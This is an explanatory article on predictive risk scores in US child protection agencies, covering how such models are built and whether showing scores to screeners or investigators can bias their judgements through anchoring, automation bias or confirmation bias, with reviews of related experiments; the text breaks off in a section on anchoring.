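# Risk scores and caseworkers' judgements: confirmation bias when scores are shown or hidden

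## What is a risk score in social services, and who sees it?

A risk score is a number, often from 1 to 20, that ranks a case by the predicted chance of a later event, which in child protection is usually the child's removal from home. The score comes from a predictive risk model, a statistical model that analysts fit to an agency's past administrative records. Benefit agencies rank claimants with similar models, but most of the field research comes from child protection in the United States, where agencies receive more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate.

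In several American counties, the staff who decide whether to investigate a family can see its risk score, but the worker who then visits the family cannot. This rule is meant to guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, read or weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. An investigator who knew the family's score might interpret what they found to fit it.

In August 2026 the US Administration for Children and Families awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions to pilot predictive models (OFA Peer TA, *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions*, 2026). The funding notice, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (Children's Bureau, 2026, HHS-2026-ACF-ACYF-CA-0037), covers both hotline tools and systems that flag high-risk cases during investigations. Nebraska, one of the ten, plans to use predictions to inform caseworkers' decisions about placement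 and reunification (Nebraska DHHS, *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare*, 2026), so the question of who sees a prediction now arises well after the first decision on a report.

### The path of a referral

A referral is a report to an agency that someone may have abused or neglected a child. American agencies received 4.365 million referrals in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024 and accepted 47.1 percent for a response, according to federal figures in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child maltreatment 2024 did abuse and neglect really decline* (2026). What happens next varies by state and county. In *Better Together* (2026), the economists Grimon and Mills describe the process in one large Colorado county where they ran a randomised trial of a risk score. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services in Pennsylvania names the county as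 Larimer in a 2024 review of the research.

About three quarters of the calls there come from people legally required to report, such as school staff, police officers and doctors. A hotline worker writes down the allegation. For most referrals, a team of about five people, including at least one supervisor, meets the following weekday morning to decide on a response. One member looks up records while another types notes into a shared document. The team discusses the allegation, the family's history with the agency and any contact with the criminal justice system until everyone agrees.

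This decision is called screening, and the workers who take part in it are screeners. They either send an investigator to the family ("screen in") or do not ("screen out"). The law limits both choices. According to a factsheet from the Child Welfare Information Gateway, a worker may screen out a report that has too little information to follow up or describes something outside the state's legal definition of abuse or neglect. Colorado law also requires the agency to investigate some allegations regardless of the family's past. The Larimer teams screen in about 30 percent of referrals, well below the national rate. Families they screen out may get an offer of voluntary help or a visit from the police, but many never learn that anyone called.

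If the team screens the family in, an investigator visits the home and speaks with the alleged victims, the alleged perpetrators and the person who made the report. Within 60 days the investigator must fill out forms on the family's strengths and weaknesses and on the child's current and future risk of harm. The investigator also decides whether to substantiate the allegation, which means to formally find that the maltreatment occurred.

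The investigator can then recommend voluntary or mandatory services and, in extreme situations, placing the child in foster care. If a judge decides that the home is not safe, the judge orders the child into out-of-home care, or keeps the child there if the agency has already removed them. The judge also sets the visits and services for the parents (Center for Justice Innovation, 2022). Some children later return to their parents, and others move to relatives or adoptive families.

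Screeners and investigators judge the same family with very different amounts of time and information. Screeners have a few minutes to read a written account of a phone call and a set of records, and they do not meet the family. Investigators have weeks and can visit the home to check, for example, whether there is food in the fridge.

### How a model turns records into a number

Researchers at the Centre for Social Data Analytics, a group in Auckland led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan, built the Larimer model. They began with about 500,000 child-referrals from 2010 to 2014, from the county and others in the state. A child-referral is one child on one report, so a call about three siblings adds three rows to the data. Each row holds several hundred facts that the agency had on file at the time, mostly about household members' earlier contact with child protection. The researchers left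 out race, ethnicity and disability. They then added whether the agency removed the child from home within two years of the referral, which was the outcome the model was to predict.

The next step is a logistic regression, which gives each fact a weight and adds the weighted facts up. If *p* is the chance of removal and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the facts on file, the model has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

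and a computer chooses the weights *b* that best fit the past cases. With hundreds of predictors, an ordinary regression would attach some weight to nearly all of them, including those that matched the outcome by luck. The developers used a variant called LASSO, which caps the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Under the cap, a predictor that adds little to the fit ends up with a weight of exactly zero and drops out. In a sister model for Allegheny County, LASSO kept 126 of 451 candidate variables, as Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, report. The agency in Larimer publishes the full list of candidates but, by agreement with the developers, not the list of survivors.

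For Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, the same group also tried two more complex methods that combine many decision trees. One predicted slightly better than LASSO, but the developers kept LASSO because it was easier to run and interpret, according to Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019), in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*.

The regression produces a probability for each child. To convert these probabilities to scores, the developers rank them from lowest to highest and divide them into twenty bands of equal size. The lowest 5 percent of referrals get a score of 1, and the highest 5 percent get a score of 20. Douglas County's cut-offs come from the whole Denver area, and because Douglas families have lower risk than their neighbours, more than 5 percent of them score 1. When a referral concerns several children, each child gets a score, and the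 screen shows the highest most prominently.

The score predicts removal, which is an action taken by agencies and courts. The records contain no direct measure of maltreatment, much of which nobody reports. The developers chose removal as one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's files, though caseworkers have some discretion over it. A family can therefore score high partly because agencies and courts responded strongly to families with similar histories in the past.

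### What the number means

The usual measure of how well such a model ranks cases is the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model gave a higher prediction to a randomly chosen child whom the agency later removed than to a randomly chosen child whom it did not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The Larimer model has an AUC of 0.76, so it orders about three in four such pairs correctly.

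A model has to be tested on cases that were not used to fit it, and this is easy to get wrong. The developers first reported an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 for the original Allegheny model, but later said this was too high because they had split some siblings between the fitting and testing data.

The AUC concerns order only. How often children with a given score leave home is a separate matter, and in Larimer the screen showed a predicted rate in the corner:

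| Score | Predicted chance of removal within two years |
|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.5 percent |
| 15 | 14 percent |
| 20 | 48 percent |

Each band holds an equal number of referrals rather than an equal range of risk, so the predicted chance of removal rises slowly for most of the scale and then steeply. A score of 15 is three quarters of 20, but the predicted chance at 15 is less than a third of that at 20. Even at 20, the predicted chance is slightly below 50%. Grimon and Mills found that workers knew the scale was uneven, but in meetings the workers seem to have discussed only the score from 1 to 20, never the percentage.

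High scores are associated with harm that child protection agencies do not record themselves. In the part of the Larimer trial where teams saw no scores, children with higher scores had more hospital visits of the kinds that doctors associate with maltreatment. The Douglas County developers looked back at children who later suffered severe, near-fatal or fatal incidents. About 27 percent of these cases had scored 19 or 20, the top two bands, on a referral more than 60 days earlier, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance. Nearly three quarters of the cases, however, had never scored that high.

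The Larimer model does not use the current allegation. The text of a new referral does not reach the state servers where the model runs, and the score depends mainly on what the agency already knew about the household. A teacher's call about a bruise would produce the same score as a call about a missed dental appointment if the family's records were the same. Workers learned this in training through two examples. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse may well score low, but state law still requires an investigation. A child with a long history may score high on a call that describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect, and the team should screen that call out.

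An investigator has to establish whether a particular event took place, but the score is a forecast of removal over the next two years, based on facts that mostly predate the event. The Douglas County trainers told staff that the scores would not show whether an allegation met the threshold for substantiation. Workers could also look up nearly all the facts behind the Larimer score themselves. The model condensed those facts into a number and gave no reasons for it.

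### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The best-known model of this kind is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh has used since August 2016. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as the first of its kind in child welfare decisions and the score as the likelihood that a child will come to harm within two years. The technical reports define the score more narrowly. Since the second version replaced the first in late 2018, the model has predicted only court-ordered removal. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, but the developers dropped that prediction because repeated calls often came from situations such as custody disputes.

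Unlike the Larimer model, the second version uses the current allegation, in the form of categories such as neglect, physical maltreatment or caregiver substance abuse. It does not use the caller's own account. Screeners had always relied heavily on the allegation, and its absence from the first version may have made the score less believable to them.

In Allegheny County, a call screener takes the report, checks names against the county's data warehouse, adds other members of the household and generates the score. A supervisor then reviews the decision. What the screener sees depends on the result. Under the rules that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described in 2024, the screener sees a number from 1 to 20 for most referrals. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead of the number, so the screener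 can't tell whether the family scored 18 or 20, and the decision defaults to screening in. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, the screen shows a low-risk label and the decision defaults to screening out. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. Under the slightly different rules of 2019, the high-risk label applied to about 24 percent of referrals.

Only call screeners and their supervisors can see any of this. If they decide to investigate, the investigator and any later caseworkers do not see the score. The department concludes from this access rule that the score does not affect findings of maltreatment, the opening of cases or removals, but it cites no test of investigators' findings to support that conclusion.

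### Three ways to hide a score

A score is shared if the worker can see it while making a given judgement, and hidden if not. The same score can be shared at screening and hidden from the worker who visits the home a day later. Agencies and researchers have hidden scores in three ways, each at a different judgement.

A trial can hide the control group's scores from everyone. Between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned households in Larimer, covering 4,681 children, to a treatment or control group. Teams looked up every referral in the tool, which displayed scores only for the treatment group. They discussed control-group referrals as usual, without a score. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Teams knew about the trial and knew that the assignment was random. The comparison shows how scores affect screening, but it can't show how seeing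 a score affects investigators, because they had no access to the tool in either group.

Some agencies let one set of workers use the score but withhold it from those who take over the case. Allegheny, Larimer and Douglas counties all withhold it from investigators. Douglas chose this as the more cautious course after what the developers call considerable debate, out of concern for investigators' clinical judgement.

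Douglas County hides the score from its screening teams until they have made a first judgement. The team reads the referral, discusses it as it would have before the tool existed and reaches a preliminary decision. It then sees the score and may change its mind, so the delay shields only the first judgement. The county chose this order after a four-week test in which teams first saw the score at the start of the discussion and later at the end. In Larimer, teams saw the score earlier. Someone read the whole allegation aloud, the supervisor usually looked up the score, and the team then deliberated knowing it.

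Screeners decide some referrals before a risk score exists. Colorado's state system matches new reports to old records overnight, so the Douglas score is not ready until the day after the call, which is too late when a child needs help the same day.

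## How can a score bias the person who sees it?

A worker who sees a risk score can misjudge a family because of at least four biases: anchoring, automation bias, confirmation bias that starts from the score, and selective adherence. All four can lead to the same wrong decision, so the decision alone rarely shows which one caused it. But each should lead to different behaviour before the decision, and a rule that prevents one may not prevent another.

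### Four ways a judgement can go wrong

Anchoring means making an estimate too close to a number seen beforehand. An investigator who sees a score of 20 before grading a child's future risk would start near the top of the scale and come down too little, however good the home looks. A score of 2 would keep the grade too low in the same way. The effect should disappear if the investigator writes down a grade before seeing the score. People also misjudge how much weight to give an algorithm relative to their own opinion. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied on the algorithm too much when their own knowledge was more useful, and too little when it was less useful.

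Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The worker treats the score as the answer and stops checking. The typical sign, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), is that people miss errors they have the information to catch. For instance, if the system had matched a mother to a stranger's record, the worker would not notice that the dates of birth differed. Vaithianathan and colleagues report that, before its tool went live, Douglas County considered the related danger that a team seeing a high score first would screen the referral in without further thought.

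*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites studies in which complex tasks and time pressure made automation bias worse, while having to answer to others reduced it. Screeners have only minutes and investigators have weeks, which suggests that screeners are more prone to this bias. But screeners in Larimer decide as a team, so they may have to answer to each other, while an investigator may be alone with the family.

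In confirmation bias, a risk score affects a caseworker's judgement by changing what the worker expects to find. A worker who expects a home to be dangerous because of its score asks more questions about danger, notices more signs of it and reads unclear signs as further proof. This can happen even if the worker forgets the number or doesn't trust it much. The final judgement then seems to rest on what the worker saw in the home, and the worker might sincerely report that the score played no part.

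Selective adherence starts from the worker's own view of the family, which may come from the allegation, an earlier case or a stereotype. The worker follows the score if it agrees with that view and finds a reason to discount it if it does not. Two workers with opposite first views would treat the same score of 20 in opposite ways.

### Why workers who ignore scores may still be biased

Supervisors in Allegheny County regularly override their tool's defaults. The score could still be biasing them, though, and their overrides do not show that investigators could safely see it too.

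In *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) defined the term broadly enough to include selective adherence, where the worker favours their own view and the score is unwelcome evidence against it. A worker who dismisses a score may therefore be showing confirmation bias, though not a bias caused by the score.

The two errors also push the judgement in opposite directions. Suppose a family has a score of 20 and the home visit goes well. If the score has triggered confirmation bias, the investigator will be more worried than the visit warrants. An investigator who already liked the family may instead discount the score and be less worried than the score and the visit together warrant. If five investigators overestimated the family's risk by 10 percentage points and five underestimated it by 10, the score would seem to have had no effect on average, even though all ten were wrong.

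A score's influence also depends on when the worker sees it. Screeners in Larimer already know the allegation when they see the score, so they have a first impression to judge it against. An investigator who received the score along with the assignment would know much less about the family, so the score could become their first impression.

*What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people diagnosing themselves with AI advice, lists four conditions that strengthen confirmation bias: a firm commitment to the first belief, ambiguous evidence, a source that seems credible, and a personal motive to reach a particular conclusion. A worker who is firmly committed to a first belief should be more likely to reject a score that contradicts it. A worker with no belief yet should be more likely to form one from a score that seems credible. Ambiguous evidence could strengthen either effect, and home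 visits produce a lot of it, such as a quiet child who may be frightened or just shy.

### First impressions and later evidence

Nickerson contrasts confirmation bias with the work of a lawyer, who knowingly builds a case for one side. Most people who select evidence this way do not realise they are doing it, and they need no personal stake in the answer. An investigator could be indifferent to whether the model is right and still look for what it predicted.

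Some of the experiments in Nickerson's review resemble an interview on a home visit. Snyder and colleagues asked people to find out whether someone they were about to meet was an extrovert. Participants tended to ask questions to which a yes would strongly support the idea and a no would count only weakly against it. Other participants, asked to check for an introvert, chose questions that favoured introversion. Extroverts and introverts were likely to answer some of the questions alike, so both groups could easily find support for whatever they were testing. "Do you ever lose patience with the children?" would work similarly, since most parents would have to say yes.

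Darley and Gross showed two groups the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. The group that believed she came from a well-off background rated her performance above grade level, while the group that believed she came from a poor one rated it below. Because it was a recording, the viewers' expectations could not have changed how the child behaved. On a real visit, however, an investigator who expects trouble may be curt, and a parent may become guarded in response. A second observer would also see that the parent was guarded but could not tell that the investigator had caused it.

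First impressions can also persist after the evidence for them has been offset or withdrawn. Peterson and DuCharme had people watch coloured chips come out of an urn and judge which of two urns it was. The first 30 draws favoured one urn and the next 30 favoured the other. The evidence was then evenly balanced, but participants still leaned towards the urn favoured first. Ross and colleagues gave people false feedback on how well they could tell real suicide notes from fake ones. Even after learning that the feedback had been arbitrary, those who had been praised rated their ability higher than those who had not. By analogy, telling an investigator halfway through a case that the score was a mistake might not undo its effect.

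None of these experiments involved a risk score, and most of the judgements were about strangers or simple puzzles. Munro (1999), in *Common errors of reasoning in child protection work*, looked for the same habits in real cases. She analysed all 45 available reports of British inquiries into child abuse cases between 1973 and 1994, nearly all of which concerned a child's death. The most persistent criticism was that professionals were slow to revise their judgement of a family. In 14 cases, workers investigated an allegation, decided that it was unfounded or that the risk was low, and then investigated further allegations poorly. One social worker decided there were no grounds for concern about a girl called Leanne White, then ignored reports from two more sets of neighbours.

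Workers could be sceptical, but mostly about evidence that contradicted what they already believed. Ten reports discussed what the children had said. Seven children denied abuse or supported their parents' account of an injury, and the social workers believed all of them. The inquiries concluded that six of the seven had been lying. The other three children said they were being abused. The workers believed none of them, though all three were telling the truth.

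Inquiries are conducted after the outcome is known, and Munro acknowledges that they are a biased sample, since workers who clung to a first view that happened to be right would seldom appear in them. She therefore also draws on a study by Farmer and Owen of 120 case conferences, the meetings at which professionals plan a child's protection. Later reviews usually endorsed the first assessment, even when it was deficient. When new suspicions arose about a boy whose case already worried the professionals, their concern grew out of proportion to the risk. But when a girl in a supposedly safe foster home reported new abuse by her brother, nobody separated them.

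In most of Munro's cases, the mistaken first view was that the child was safe. If a score can take the place of a first impression, low scores deserve as much suspicion as high ones, because an investigator who saw a score of 2 might discount a real warning. But a score could also correct a first view. Sixteen of the 45 reports criticised workers for failing to use the family's past history, and the Colorado scores mainly summarise that history. When Douglas County was deciding when to show its score, one argument for showing it early was that this might reduce confirmation bias.

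In *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment*, an ethical review of a proposed New Zealand model, Dare (2013) recommended training staff to guard against confirmation bias when they deal with families the model has flagged.

### A home visit in odds

Probability theory gives a standard for how much a visit should change an investigator's mind. It is easiest to apply with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For a score of 20 in Larimer, the chance of removal is 48 percent, so the odds are 0.48 / 0.52, or about 0.92.

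New evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if removal follows / chance of the evidence if it does not)

Suppose the investigator finds food in the fridge, relaxed children and a parent who can explain the injury. Suppose also that investigators find this in 30 percent of the homes from which an agency later removes a child and in 60 percent of the others. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, so the odds of removal fall from 0.92 to 0.46, which is a probability of about 32 percent. Counting families gives the same result. Of 1,000 families that score 20, 480 will have a child removed and 520 will not. The visit goes well for 144 of the 480 and 312 of the 520, so 144 of the 456 families with good visits, or about 32 percent, will have a child removed.

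Suppose the score has led the investigator to expect danger, so the parent's explanation sounds rehearsed and the children seem too well behaved. The investigator treats the visit as mildly alarming, with a ratio of 1.5, and the estimated risk rises by 10 points to 58 percent, when the visit should have lowered it by 16 points.

The other mechanisms produce different numbers from the same visit. The ratios below are invented for illustration, as is the last investigator's estimate of 10 percent before seeing the score.

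| How the investigator reasons | Risk before the visit | Ratio applied | Risk after the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound updating | 48 percent | 0.5 | 32 percent |
| Anchoring (moves too little) | 48 percent | 0.75 | 41 percent |
| Automation bias (ignores the visit) | 48 percent | 1 | 48 percent |
| Confirmation bias started by the score | 48 percent | 1.5 | 58 percent |
| Selective adherence (discards the score) | 10 percent | 0.5 | 5 percent |

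Nickerson reviews evidence that people often do only half of this calculation, considering how well an observation fits their favoured hypothesis but not how well it fits the alternative. A messy living room is consistent with neglect, but it also fits most homes with small children, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should hardly change the estimate.

### Counting the family's history twice

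An investigator can read every piece of evidence fairly and still reach the wrong estimate of the risk. Suppose the investigator sees the score of 20, opens the file and finds a long history of referrals. In the county as a whole, a long history might be twice as common among children who are later removed as among those who are not, so the investigator doubles the odds from 0.92 to 1.85. This raises the estimated risk from 48 to about 65 percent.

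The investigator mistakenly counts the history twice, because it is already in the score. Grimon and Mills report that most of the Larimer model's predictive power comes from household members' past involvement with child protection. In the data for the Douglas model, 93 of the candidate predictors describe earlier referrals, including the number in the previous 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. The investigator needs the ratio among families who score 20. Most of those families have a long history whether or not removal follows, so the ratio is probably close to 1 and the risk should stay near 48 percent.

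If this investigator then reads the reassuring visit correctly and halves the odds, the estimate falls to 48 percent. The table shows the same figure for automation bias, although that investigator ignored the visit.

An old file can contain information that the score hasn't already counted. The models use counts and categories, so a case note describing what a parent did the last time a worker visited may add something new. The models also differ in what they include. The Larimer score leaves out the current allegation, so a screening team should consider it alongside the score. Allegheny's second version includes the type of allegation, so a screener who raises the risk again because the call concerned neglect has partly counted it twice. Workers in Larimer can't avoid double counting completely, because the agency does not publish which predictors the final model kept.

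Economists call it correlation neglect when people treat overlapping pieces of information as if they were independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that, under some conditions, people who make this error decide worse with an informative prediction than without one. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists predictions from an AI system. The radiologists neglected the overlap between the predictions and their own information, and they also gave the predictions too little weight. On average, the predictions did not improve their performance.

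### Telling sound use from bias

The score can properly change an investigator's starting estimate of risk, but it should not change how they interpret the visit. If the same reassuring visit halves the odds for two Larimer families, the risk falls from 14 to about 7.5 percent for the family that scored 15, and to 32 percent for the family that scored 20. Two investigators who saw identical homes could therefore both be right to reach different estimates. An investigator would be biased if they judged the same explanation from a parent to be rehearsed only when the family had the higher score.

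The score also has to be relevant to the decision the worker is making. It predicts removal, so an investigator could reasonably use it when considering how closely to follow a family. But starting from 48 percent when deciding whether to substantiate the allegation would be a mistake, even if the arithmetic were correct.

Searching harder in a high-scoring home can make sense, because a hidden danger is more likely there. But it produces more findings even if the homes are the same. If each check has a 10 percent chance of finding a problem in any home, five checks will find at least one problem 41 percent of the time, and ten checks will do so 65 percent of the time. An investigator who does twice as many checks in a high-scoring home would be wrong to take the longer list of problems as proof that the score was right.

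Doubting surprising evidence can be reasonable. An anonymous complaint about a family that a worker knows well may deserve less weight than one about strangers. The workers in Munro's reports look biased because they questioned children who reported abuse but accepted the word of children who might have been too frightened to report it.

Worse findings for families with high scores therefore don't prove that seeing the score biased the investigator. Any model that predicts something useful would produce this pattern, even if it influenced no one. Grimon and Mills found that Larimer's investigators, who did not have the tool, also gave higher risk ratings to families with higher scores.

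A better test would randomly show or hide the score while investigators judge the same recorded visit, much as Darley and Gross did with their videotape. They would rate each observation separately, such as the parent's explanation or the state of the kitchen, before rating the overall risk. If they update soundly, the score should affect only the overall rating. If it also changes their ratings of the kitchen, it has affected how they read the evidence. A recording would miss any bias in what investigators choose to look at or ask, so a field trial would also have to record which rooms they inspected and whom they interviewed.

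Reviewers who do not know which caseworkers saw a score can check written assessments for bias. Macdonald, Lewis and colleagues (2014), in *The SAAF Study*, planned a similar review for a trial of a structured assessment form in six English children's services departments. Researchers would grade 180 assessments without knowing which social workers had used the form. One item on their grading schedule was whether the author considered other plausible explanations and gave reasons for preferring one. Reviewers could use the same item to check whether investigators who see a high score stop considering innocent explanations.

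Studies of real cases also need an outcome that the investigator does not control. Dare's New Zealand model predicted substantiated maltreatment. If seeing a high score made investigators more likely to substantiate, their bias would make the model appear more accurate. James, McLeod and colleagues (2019), in *Using family network data in child protection services*, tried to limit a similar problem in another New Zealand model. They left out the number of earlier reports that workers had referred for further investigation, so that old decisions would be less likely to reinforce themselves. Hospital records are a more independent check, though they miss harm that never reaches a doctor.

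With such an outcome, researchers could apply a statistical test from *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), which checks whether experts' judgements contain information about what happens later that the recorded data lacks. Investigators who visit a home should be able to add something to the agency's records. If their judgements passed the test when the score was hidden but failed when it was visible, that would suggest the investigators had begun to repeat the score. Passing would not prove that they were unbiased, because an investigator can learn something real from a visit and still exaggerate it.

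## What do experiments show about seeing a score before or after judging?

An experimenter can keep the facts of a case the same and change only the score, which no agency can do with a real family. Most of these experiments have used short written cases, known as vignettes. Few participants were caseworkers, and only some experiments tested whether the timing of the score matters.

### Lawyers and judges on removing a child

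Trail (2024), in *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making*, surveyed about 250 American lawyers, judges and law students with experience in child welfare or juvenile law. They read about Jonas, a 10-year-old in a case of neglect and possible medical neglect, and Carlos, a 5-year-old in a case of possible neglect. Trail took both stories from real Texas cases in which the parties disagreed about removal. Participants imagined they were the judge and rated, on a six-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely", whether they would take the child into state custody, place him in a foster home or leave him with his mother.

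Participants then saw a risk score from an imaginary tool modelled on Allegheny's and answered the same questions again. Trail chose a low, medium or high score at random, separately for each child. Each score appeared as a number with the word "low", "medium" or "high", and participants read that the algorithm was 90 percent accurate.

People who saw a high score were then more willing to take the child into custody than people who saw a low one. After allowing for their first answers, the gap was about 0.6 points for Jonas and 0.8 for Carlos. High scores also made people less willing to leave the child with his mother, by about 0.9 points for Jonas and 0.8 for Carlos. Answers after a medium score mostly fell in between. An average shift of less than one point could come from a few people changing their minds completely or from many moving by a single step. Participants' confidence hardly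 changed, averaging about 3.6 out of 5 before and after they saw the score.

The survey's main weakness is that nobody answered twice without seeing a score. Trail concludes that even a medium score pushes decisions towards removal, but it compared people who saw a medium score with people who saw a low one. The same gap would appear if the medium score had no effect and the low score made people less willing to remove the child. The repeated questions also began "Given the new predictive risk modeling score", which may have led participants to think they were supposed to use it.

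The shifts don't prove bias either, because someone who believed that a tool was 90 percent accurate would be right to give it a lot of weight. Trail points out that no real child welfare model is that accurate, so workers who knew the true figures might change their judgements less. The sample included only ten judges, too few to show whether judges respond differently from lawyers. Because everyone judged the case before seeing the score, the survey can't show what would have happened if the score had come first.

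Trail added the words to the numbers to avoid ambiguity, but people can also interpret the words differently. In *What's risk got to do with it*, McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues gave judges and probation officers hypothetical cases of young offenders. The higher the probability of reoffending, the more likely they were to order or recommend placement outside the home, and the young person's race did not change this. But they seemed to rely on their own idea of what a risk category meant instead of the evidence behind it. A worker who took "high risk" to mean that removal was almost certain would misread a score of 20 in Larimer, where the predicted chance is 48 percent.

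### Tests of automation bias and selective adherence

Trail recorded what participants thought before they saw the score, but the main analysis did not test whether they gave more weight to scores that matched their initial view. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just Like I Thought*, looked for this selective adherence among 124 Dutch police officers. In an online survey, the officers read about a burglary, an ATM robbery and a stabbing. For each incident, they had to choose which of two places to go to in order to help close off the area, and a mock AI system recommended one.

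The researchers had interviewed other officers to find out which place most would consider right. Those interviewed said that ATM robbers, for example, nearly always escape by motorway in fast cars, so the expected choice was the place near the motorway. The system recommended the expected place or the other one at random. On a scale from 1 to 7, officers in the experiment gave the expected recommendations an average trust rating of about 5.3 and the unexpected ones about 4.9.

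Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, though the link was weak. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28 percent higher odds of following the system, with a margin of error from almost no difference to about 62 percent higher. At that rate, the gap in trust between expected and unexpected recommendations would raise the odds by only about 10 percent, moving an officer from a 50 percent chance of following the system to about 52 percent.

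Selten and colleagues concluded that confirmation bias was a greater risk than automation bias in this kind of work. But they inferred each officer's own view from the interviews instead of asking for it before the system made its recommendation. They also dropped from the analysis a group that had received no recommendation. An officer who went to the motorway could have been following the system or already planning to go there. It can also be reasonable to give less trust to advice that contradicts years of sound experience.

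Selten and colleagues compare their result with experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who asked people to evaluate teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, made by either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed predictions of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

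Alon-Barkat and Busuioc later repeated the design with Dutch civil servants and again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either. They ran this study shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and they suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, selective adherence may depend on a workforce's recent experience, and one office's result may not hold in another.

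*Learning from an Unknown DGP* reanalyses data from Vodrahalli and colleagues that fit the similar response to algorithms and experts. People changed their estimates by similar amounts whether the researchers labelled the same advice as human or AI. An investigator might therefore react to a colleague's warning about a family much as they would to a score.

In the largest of these experiments with professionals, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Some used a generic AI system that discriminated, and others used one built to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. Participants' choices reflected their own preferences about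 as much with AI advice as without it.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (January 2025), the Commission's own account of this work, argues for going beyond human checks alone. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that a caseworker would notice if a score were unfair to one group of families. But it compared two kinds of advice, so it does not show whether people would have resisted the discriminatory system better if they had formed their own view first.

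### Forecasts made with and without a score

Green and Chen tested this directly in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). They recruited 1,156 people online to forecast whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, and 732 to forecast whether borrowers would default on loans. Each person read 40 short profiles of real cases and estimated the chance of that outcome from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of 10. The researchers fitted a predictive model to each kind of case and rounded its forecasts to the same steps.

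Participants were randomly assigned to one of six formats. One group never saw the model's forecast, and another saw it next to each profile. A third group read the profile, entered a forecast, saw the model's forecast and then entered a final one. The other groups saw the model's forecast with an added feature, such as an explanation or the outcome of the previous case.

Participants earned a bonus for accuracy according to a formula called the Brier score:

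score = 1 − (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a borrower who repaid the loan, a forecast of 0 percent scores 1, a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.75, and a forecast of 100 percent scores 0. The average scores were as follows.

| Who made the forecast | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People who never saw the model's forecast | 0.750 | 0.757 |
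| People who saw it next to the profile | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who judged first, before seeing it | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| The same people, after seeing it | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People who judged first ended up more accurate than people who saw the model's forecast at once, but the difference was tiny, at 0.03 standard deviations for defendants and 0.05 for borrowers. The p-values of 0.041 and 0.019 are not strong evidence, because this was one of four alternative formats that the researchers compared with the simple display, although the results for defendants and borrowers agreed. People who judged first also had to think about each case twice, which might have helped them by itself.

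People who judged each case before seeing the model's forecast for it made initial forecasts that were already much more accurate than those of the group without a score. They had seen the model's forecasts for earlier cases and apparently learned from them. Their initial forecasts for defendants improved over the 40 cases. For borrowers, most of the improvement came right after the first case.

Earlier exposure to scores makes it harder to treat a first judgement as independent. A screening team in Douglas County reaches a preliminary decision before it sees the score, but after months of seeing scores on other families, the team may have learned to judge in line with the model. In the Larimer trial, the same teams discussed families with and without scores, so what they learned from one group could have affected how they judged the other. Investigators who aren't shown scores would not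 have this experience unless they used to work in screening.

The experiment also casts doubt on whether people can tell a good forecast from a bad one. Green and Chen compared reliance on the model in ten cases, covering the five formats that included a model forecast in each of the two settings. Participants relied more on the model when it was more accurate in only one of these cases. In three others, all about defendants, they relied on it less when it was more accurate.

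Explanations did not solve the problem. An earlier experiment by Green and Chen had found that people double-counted facts already included in the model's forecast, so one group in the 2019 study also saw which facts had raised or lowered the forecast. This did not improve their accuracy. In the Dutch police experiment, explanations did not significantly change trust. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) found that explanations combining text and pictures increased retired police officers' trust in a predictive policing system but did not improve their decisions.

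### Does writing down a judgement first help?

People who judge a case before seeing its score have both learned about the case and committed to an answer by the time they see the score. An anchoring experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026) changed only the order of the information. Participants made eight numerical estimates, each after reading some background and seeing a high or low number. Some saw the number before the background and others after it, but nobody recorded an estimate in between.

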